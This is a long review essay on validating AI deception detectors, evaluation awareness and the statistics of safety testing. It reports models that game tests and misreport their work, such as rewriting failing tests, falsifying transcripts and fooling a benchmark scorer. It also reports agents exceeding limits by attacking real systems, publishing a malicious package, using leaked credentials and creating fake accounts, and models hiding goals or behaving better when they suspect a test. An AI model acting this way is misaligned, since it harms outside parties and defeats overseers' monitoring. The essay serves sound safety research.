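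Researchers can instead take labels from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it will hide something from the user, there is little doubt that the label is correct. But this method catches only the lies that the model planned in writing, and labels all others as honest answers. Such data would favour the kind of detector that Google DeepMind warned about, which reacts only to open admissions and would miss a future model that did not write down its plans.

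Researchers can try to create a known case of deception by training a model to hold a belief and deny it. But training acts on what the model says, so they still face the original question of whether it also acquired the belief. The better the model hides the belief, the harder this is to check. Smith and colleagues see most promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

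Natural behaviour offers better evidence when a model acts as well as talks. If the company's assistant had rewritten the two failing tests so that they passed, then said it had repaired the program, its actions would be evidence of what it knew. But natural cases have more rival explanations than constructed ones, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents since then that could be studied, in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked organisations and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. Each incident would still need to be investigated before anyone could use it as a labelled example.

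A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a developer needs evidence that it does before taking an expensive step, such as pausing a deployment, in response to an alarm.

### From instructed lies to unprompted ones

Most deception probes are based on one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that Goldowsky-Dill's team presented the same factual statement as a model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a linear probe to tell the two apart, leaving out the last five tokens so that it could not just learn whether the statement was true. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model playing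 a trading bot conceals insider trading from its manager.

The most quoted result was that the probe caught 96 per cent of lies in a role-playing dataset while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scored each answer by the average of its token scores. With the same probe and activations, but the threshold set as the original paper described, detection fell to 73.2 per cent.

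Natarajan and colleagues tested the same method on ten datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689. Tailoring the training instructions to a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, could raise the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe reached only 0.721. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it, which is harder when nobody has seen an example of it.

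*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) made the failures of deception detectors easier to see. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, in seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). On most of the datasets, probes trained on lies that models were instructed to tell did little better than guessing when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question that they have shown they can answer. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which means it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

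Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from the difference in a model's activations between questions it can answer and questions nobody can answer, with the same denial written after both. The direction separated identically worded lies and honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The Llama model, for example, replied "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, so the wording could not help tell them apart. But when they allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

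Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In a related dataset, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama responses, and it disagreed with 34 per cent of the "lie" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones. The checker can be wrong too, but a detector can't be expected to match labels like these.

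In July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues compared instructed and unprompted lies more directly in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They gave models a damaging fact, for example that a refugee shelter had received only 60 per cent of its promised supplies, and then asked about the subject. They usually added an instruction to deceive, but sometimes the model misled the user without one. The detector's AUROC across both kinds of lie was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

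These averages say little about unprompted lies, which made up only 9 and 4 per cent of the total. The researchers therefore measured how often the detector gave a deceptive answer a higher score than a truthful answer to the same request. For instructed lies this was between 90 and 100 per cent of the time. For unprompted lies the results were much worse:

| Model | Unprompted lies in the test | Ranked correctly, detector trained on the model's own answers | Ranked correctly, detector trained on ready-made answers | Flagged at the threshold in use |
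|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 271 | 61% | 54% | 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 122 | 72% | 53% | 2% |

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many relied on omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one scenario, explosives had passed through a shipping checkpoint. Both of Llama-3.3-70B's answers said so in nearly the same words, and the detector gave both a score of 0.09. Only the answer labelled truthful added that all shipments had arrived without incident, so I would trust the detector over the label here.

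Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, reports much better transfer on another model, Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on unprompted deception, close to the 0.934 of a probe trained on unprompted cases. This was the best result from several ways of reading the activations. Probes trained to classify the type of deception correctly identified only 16 per cent of unprompted fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. Steering gave some evidence that instructed and unprompted deception have a common cause. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication made about 97 per cent of unprompted fabrications honest, compared with 35 per cent for random directions, though the number of scenarios was small. The two studies used different models, scenarios and labels, so their results may differ because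 the lies in one were more blatant than in the other.

More unprompted lies with reliable labels would help settle this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a possible source, a set of 112 customer-service cases. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score the conversation that follows only if this answer is correct. In that conversation, the model has a business reason to refuse but no instruction to lie. Of 18 models, some rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others made them in several kinds of business. The initial check rules out plain ignorance, but because it comes before the incentive, it can't rule out that the incentive changed the model's belief.

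### Test models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for better evidence of belief in models trained to lie. They surveyed seven families of existing test models and found little sign that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some fabricate citations, some underperform at maths in English, and some have a fixed belief about the user's gender. All 13 mention this hidden behaviour or belief in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

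Because the researchers had also trained the chain of thought, they looked for effects of the belief outside it. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French. On unfamiliar tasks like this, the gender models based on the newer Qwen acted on the intended belief 78 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that they held the belief, since a model won't always show what it believes on such tasks.

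Existing detectors did badly on these models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so the threshold was again part of the problem. Training seems to explain only the failure of the second probe, "did you lie?". When Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, that probe reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the first probe in the table still did no better than guessing.

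A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those lies because the chain of thought showed what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues recognise a circularity in all such tests. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a way of detecting the lie, so researchers can only test on lies that somebody can already detect by some means.

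### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues avoided much of the labelling problem during training. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and in nearly all of them the label depends on whether a statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. A reader can therefore label it without studying the model. The researchers estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. They trained several probes on the data, including ones that combine many layers and tokens, and then tested them where the transcript often doesn't reveal the answer:

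| New setting | Evidence of what the model believed or did | AUROC of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents secretly working on a second task | The agent's actions | Up to 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks |
| Wrong answers given after a hint | Without the hint, the model gave a different answer ten times out of ten | Close to 1 for the best probes on larger models |
| Political questions that Chinese models often answer falsely | An outside model's judgement that the answer is false | At least 0.98 on five of six models |
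| Denials of a hidden goal by eight trained models | The training, and a monitor that read the chain of thought | 0.90 to 0.997 on five models, 0.63 to 0.83 on three |

This is the best evidence so far that probes can transfer well beyond the lies they were trained on. Seven of the eight models in the last row came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse. Performance on the first setting was still improving when the training data ran out. The probes also slightly outperformed language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and cost much less.

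However, the agents in the first setting had instructions to pursue the second task, so their sabotage was prompted. The political test is closer to natural deception because no researcher planted the behaviour. But the researchers kept only answers that the outside model rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which excluded the kind of half-disclosure that the detector failed on in the July study.

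For hidden goals, a simpler method worked as well as the probes. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. The probes were better at catching sabotage.

It is hard to know what it means when a deception detector flags nothing. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, a deception probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users, so an auditor who happened to log in as a free user would have found nothing. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users doesn't believe it has the goal of promoting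 the provider.

The probe's other failure was on a model that underperforms at maths, where its AUROC was 0.63. This rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, and the researchers argue that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal. They may be right, and they used activation oracles as a further check. But to explain a missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, researchers need evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from another unvalidated detector, because otherwise no missed lie could count against the probe.

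### What would justify relying on a detector

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a deception detector. Auditors can use it as one of several tools for deciding where to look, and a moderate signal is enough for this. A developer can also use it to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping our control".

Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 20 per cent that the model has such a goal. The model denies it, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent stays silent. If the detector catches 90 per cent of such lies, the probability falls to

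0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5 per cent

If the detector catches only 9 per cent of lies, as with Llama-3.1-8B's unprompted ones, the probability is still about 19 per cent. Asking a hundred more questions won't help much if the detector misses every lie for the same reason, as it did with the free users.

The developer therefore needs to know how often a detector catches lies like the ones it fears. Cooney and colleagues propose measuring this with a contest between two teams. One team builds models with hidden goals, shows by separate means that the models hold the relevant beliefs, and tries to make their lies undetectable, while the other tries to catch the lies without too many false alarms. Cooney and colleagues did not train their own models against the detectors, so their results don't yet provide this detection rate. Even a good contest might be too easy a test of the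 detectors, because the first team would have far less computing power than a company training a leading model.

Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps a player win, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector is useful. Researchers would have to vary the game, since a detector could do well in Werewolf just by recognising which player has the werewolf's role. They would also have to show that the detector helps a player who can already read the opponent's chain of thought.

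On present evidence, a company could reasonably use probes like those trained on FIBS to choose which of its agents' actions a person should review. The reviewer can check each flag against the record, so a false alarm takes up some time, while a correct flag may prevent harm. No study so far supports using the absence of flags to conclude that a model has no hidden goal.

Deployment could improve the evidence for the first use. It would show how many false alarms the detector raises in real work, and some agents' reports would conflict with their logs, as with the two failed tests. Deployment would do much less for the second use. Only lies exposed by some other check would come to light, and those will tend to be the clumsier ones. If a model falsely denies having a goal it hasn't yet acted on, the logs will contain no evidence against the denial. A company that waited for confirmed cases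 of that kind would get them only after the harm the detector was supposed to prevent.

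## Models that misjudge or detect whether they are being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from real work could behave well in tests and badly at work without lying, so a lie detector would have nothing to catch. Evaluation awareness may change a model's behaviour for harmless reasons, much as people drive more carefully near a police car, or because the model is trying to pass the test.

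Suppose the company wants to know how often its assistant breaks rules while working on code. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the assistant suspects a test, *m*<sub>s</sub> its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *m*<sub>u</sub> its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = *a* *m*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *a*) *m*<sub>u</sub>

The same formula gives the rate in real use, but with a different *a*. As an invented example, suppose the assistant never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 8 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of real tasks, the company measures a rate of 0.8 per cent, while the rate in real use is 7.6 per cent. If the next version suspects a test in 99 per cent of test runs and still 5 per cent of real tasks, the measured rate falls to 0.08 per cent, which looks like a tenfold improvement,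 but the rate in real use is still 7.6 per cent.

If a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment, more test runs would only measure its test behavior more precisely. Making the tests look realistic to people may not help either, because the model may react to a cue that no tester noticed.

A model that thinks the services it uses are simulated may also misbehave more in a test than it would around real people in deployment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore separate this suspicion from the suspicion that somebody is testing the model's alignment, which may make it misbehave less. Testers who see signs of both don't know in which direction to correct their result.

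### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and unexpectedly found a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

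The obvious objection is that the steering itself caused the misbehaviour, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in AuditBench.

Two comparisons can help separate the explanations. The first is the usual control of subtracting random directions of the same size. This control would not reveal whether the original direction also represents something else, as it might, such as wariness of suspicious requests. So researchers should also subtract the original direction in situations that the model already treats as real. If the model misbehaves more there too, the steering is doing something other than removing suspicion.

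A later experiment by Anthropic shows why comparing an altered model with an untouched one isn't enough. An internal research model had been attacking a real company's systems before it backed off. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they wrote a neutral opening for its reasoning, it stopped 14 per cent of the time, and when the opening stated that the target was real, it always stopped. The content of the statement clearly mattered, but its effect should be measured against the 14 per cent baseline, because even a neutral opening made the model stop more often.

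If the Sonnet 4.5 result holds up in such comparisons, it is good evidence that the 0 per cent was misleading, and a developer can act on that without knowing the true rate. It is much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8 per cent. The subtraction only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The remaining suspicion may have lowered the figure, while side effects of steering may have raised it. The tests also used situations that ordinary users may rarely create. To validate the 8 per cent as a forecast, Anthropic would have to compare it with how often the same misbehaviour occurred after release.

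### Suspicions that models don't write down

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but they will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and checked these cases with other methods. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the later Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without saying so in writing.

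Nobody has an independent record of what the model suspected, so the 29 per cent figure is only as reliable as the tools behind it. But testers know which conversations were tests, so they can run the same tools on real ones. If the tools report unspoken suspicion almost as often in real conversations, they are probably responding to something other than suspicion, or the model suspects tests everywhere.

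Anthropic again found considerable evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Its interpretability analyses also indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that those actions were transgressive. The company judged the model's overall behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Within months, incidents on real systems showed that Mythos 5 was considerably worse.

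### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the cues in artificial tests by using real conversations. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes a recent conversation, deletes the older model's response and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then measures how often the new responses contain misbehaviour and uses those rates to predict what will happen after release. Once the model is in use, OpenAI can measure the same rates in real traffic and compare them with its forecast, which is a more direct check than most other tests of AI behaviour get.

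*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed about as much evaluation awareness in replayed conversations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays of GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance.

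Forecasts of the size of the change were tested in fewer comparisons. Among the large changes, the replays had a smaller error than the previous model's real-world rate in 8 of 11 cases, and a smaller error than challenging prompts in all 4. If the methods were equally accurate, results at least this favourable to the replays would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time in the first comparison and about 6 per cent in the second. Limiting the results to large changes is also a problem, because developers only find out after release which changes were large.

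Replays can also find problems that nobody was looking for. AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI used 1.3 million conversations and discovered a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that traditional tests had missed.

Deployment simulation cannot detect very rare behaviour. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an assistant that handled a million messages a day could misbehave five times a day. The simulated conversations also come from people who were talking to the older model, so they leave out the new kinds of requests people will make if the new model can do more.

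Agents are the hardest case because their next actions depend on files and programs that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI simulates the results of their tool calls, which could bring back the signs of testing that real conversations were supposed to remove. Järviniemi and colleagues used a different simulator, and in 89 per cent of runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Other models said this much less often, so a simulator that works for one model may fail for its successor.

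Companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. OpenAI has examined whether public conversations, such as those in WildChat, could be used instead.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5's task was to steal a piece of data from a fictional company. To do this, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, after spending most of the session trying to get an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

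Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this account and wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

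Most of the evidence for the new interpretation comes from experiments on the transcripts. Investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Investigators also added signs that the servers were real and replayed the run from the point where the model committed to the package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. It gave up that route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22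 per cent of replays.

These replays have their own weakness, since each begins with a long record of harmful actions that the model may simply continue. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It does not attribute this failure to the model recognising that it was being tested. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably not have helped, because few users leave a model working unattended on an impossible hacking task for ten hours or more.

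### What the activations added

The investigators also examined Mythos 5's activations to see whether it privately doubted what it wrote. They used natural language autoencoders and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. In 44 of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder descriptions called the environment real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told investigators that its actions were harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example that the model was "building a justification for continuing".

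Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The company trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

That caution is justified, because the 44 actions, or 19 per cent, mean little until somebody knows how often the autoencoder describes a simulated environment as real. Anthropic could find out by running the tool on its later simulations of the incident, where the right answer is known. One published description calls a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded", but a model might represent a wallet that way simply because the wallet seems to work, even inside a game. On rationalisation, Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the descriptions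 may merely summarise that text.

For the internal research model, the investigators did have a comparison. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but then continued anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But on this question, at most 15 of the answers in which the model refused to attack a real target can have been of that kind. At the same rate, fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to show the sign, and there would be about an even chance of finding none.

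Even a perfect reading of the model's doubts might not have predicted its actions. The replays made Mythos 5 write far more often that the target might be real, but it carried on just as often. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between what models said and did in a different incident, where six of seven models frequently continued an attack that, when asked separately, they said would harm real people. Investigators learned more about what would stop a model by changing the transcript than by reading activations.

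The internal evidence matters more for deciding what to do next. Developers need to improve Mythos 5's judgement if it honestly misread its surroundings, but if it was rationalising, they also have to worry about monitors that rely on its reasoning. Anthropic could test for this problem without examining the model's activations. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about 50 per cent once the investigators removed the reasoning.

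Anthropic's probe classifiers for cyberattacks would have raised an alarm, since they flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three main incidents. However, many of the flagged turns came before the model reached the public internet, while it was still doing what the exercise required. The probes therefore detected hacking but did not distinguish permitted hacking from the hacking that got Anthropic into trouble.

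### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they already knew they were in a test. About 1,200 agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the evaluation group METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, lists as its main data sources more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, but no activations.

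The investigators could learn a lot without them, because the agents openly discussed how to fool the benchmark's scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Reading the model's written reasoning was less useful in the Mythos 5 case, where the dispute was over whether that reasoning was sincere.

Transcripts can also be inaccurate. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Internal evidence might help expose these substitutions if it reflects the command the agent meant to run, but it would also add to an enormous amount of material. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to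 leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Better behaviour or better detection

The UK institute's own incident, also in July, again raised the question of evaluation awareness. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept the code.

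Anthropic and the institute each built simulations to see whether other models would do similar things:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action, Anthropic's simulation | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, UK institute's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the four models in both simulations. The two newer models did better, but the size of the improvement differed between the simulations. Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than half as much as Mythos 5 in the first and about one two-hundredth as much in the second. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's count included steps such as faking an identity. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke misbehaviour, so neither column estimates how often these models would attack someone in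 real use.

The newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of the institute's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or just recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which gives more credit to improved training.

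Anthropic has some evidence that extra training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and for respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so the extra exercises might have taught the model to recognise that kind of test.

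Researchers could investigate this dispute with the method from the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They would subtract a direction for evaluation awareness from Mythos 5.1 while it works through the institute's scenarios, and subtract random directions in a second set of runs. If attacks stayed rare in both sets, training would explain more of the low attack rate, provided that the model had stopped suspecting a test. If attacks became common only in the first set, the 0.3 per cent would be no more reassuring than Sonnet 4.5's zero.

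## What a record of testing proves about rare and new situations

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and somebody notices every failure, a record with no failures doesn't rule out failures too rare to have happened yet. It is also weak evidence about kinds of input that nobody has tried. Statistics helps far more with rare failures than with new inputs.

### The rule of three

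Let *p* be the probability that the company's assistant does something dangerous in any one conversation. The probability that it does nothing dangerous in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

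Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, an assistant that has completed one million conversations without a failure could still fail as often as three times in every million. At a billion conversations a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. To bring this limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three billion conversations without a failure. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the record alone can't show that.

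The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that later inputs come from the same mix as the tested ones. Deployment violates all three assumptions. Users copy jailbreaks from one another, so failures come in clusters. If 1,000 people supplied the million conversations and each asked much the same thing repeatedly, the record counts as closer to 1,000 independent trials than a million. Developers also update their models. The company can reduce both problems by sampling more widely and testing each version separately, but it can't control what people will ask next year.

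For an interpretability tool, *n* is often much smaller than the number of cases tested. Suppose the company's probe scored those million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and caught all 100. Only those 100 test whether the probe misses harm, because the other 999,900 can only show whether it raises false alarms. The probe could therefore still miss 3 per cent of harmful conversations, and even that figure assumes the company found all the harmful conversations by some other means.

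Auditing tools get even fewer trials. If a tool found the planted flaw in each of 14 models, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such flaws would still be 19 per cent (1 − 0.05<sup>1/14</sup>). A detector of strategic deception that nobody has tried on a confirmed case has no trials from which to calculate a limit.

### Why engineers gave up on proving it by testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

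Repairing each fault as it turns up can take too long to make a program reliable enough. The common bugs turn up first, so each one left is harder to find and its removal improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed bugs. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

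Faster testing can help. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that received only one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing from this. A company with a chat assistant, however, can run thousands of test conversations at once. But a person or program has to judge every answer, and judging explanations and suspected lies is usually the slow part.

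Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a clean record. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, then

probability of another *t* hours without a failure = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

So the system has only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failure. The same formula applies to conversations. After a million conversations without a failure, and with no other grounds for confidence, the company's assistant has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through the next billion without one.

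Anyone who wants more confidence than the testing itself supports must have it before the testing begins. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, people who want a median of a million hours before the first failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe in the million before they start. That belief also needs evidence, which often comes from the record of the method that produced the system. If a method has succeeded in all *n* similar projects, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An interpretability method that worked on ten models would therefore have an 11/12 chance of working on the eleventh, provided that the eleventh resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and this is at least as true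 of two neural networks.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

### Multiplying two small numbers

A developer might combine safeguards in the hope of reaching a very low failure rate, but multiplying their individual rates may not give the true combined rate. For example, if the assistant fails once in a thousand conversations and the probe misses one failure in a thousand, multiplying gives one uncaught failure per million conversations.

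This is correct only if the two fail independently. Aircraft engineers tried the same idea by asking separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would make different mistakes. Experiments showed that this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

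Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are hard, and that the assistant and a second detector each fail on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each then fails in one conversation in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard conversations, both fail together in one conversation in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all conversations. Joint failures may be more common still if the second detector is a probe, because a probe reads the assistant's own activations, and whatever makes the assistant fail may make the probe fail too. The company could measure how often both fail, but joint failures are so rare that it would need the enormous number of trials it was trying to avoid.

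### Hundreds of millions of miles

Self-driving cars are the best example of a company trying to collect that many trials. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves against American drivers. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a single death. A fleet that did have accidents would need more:

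| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

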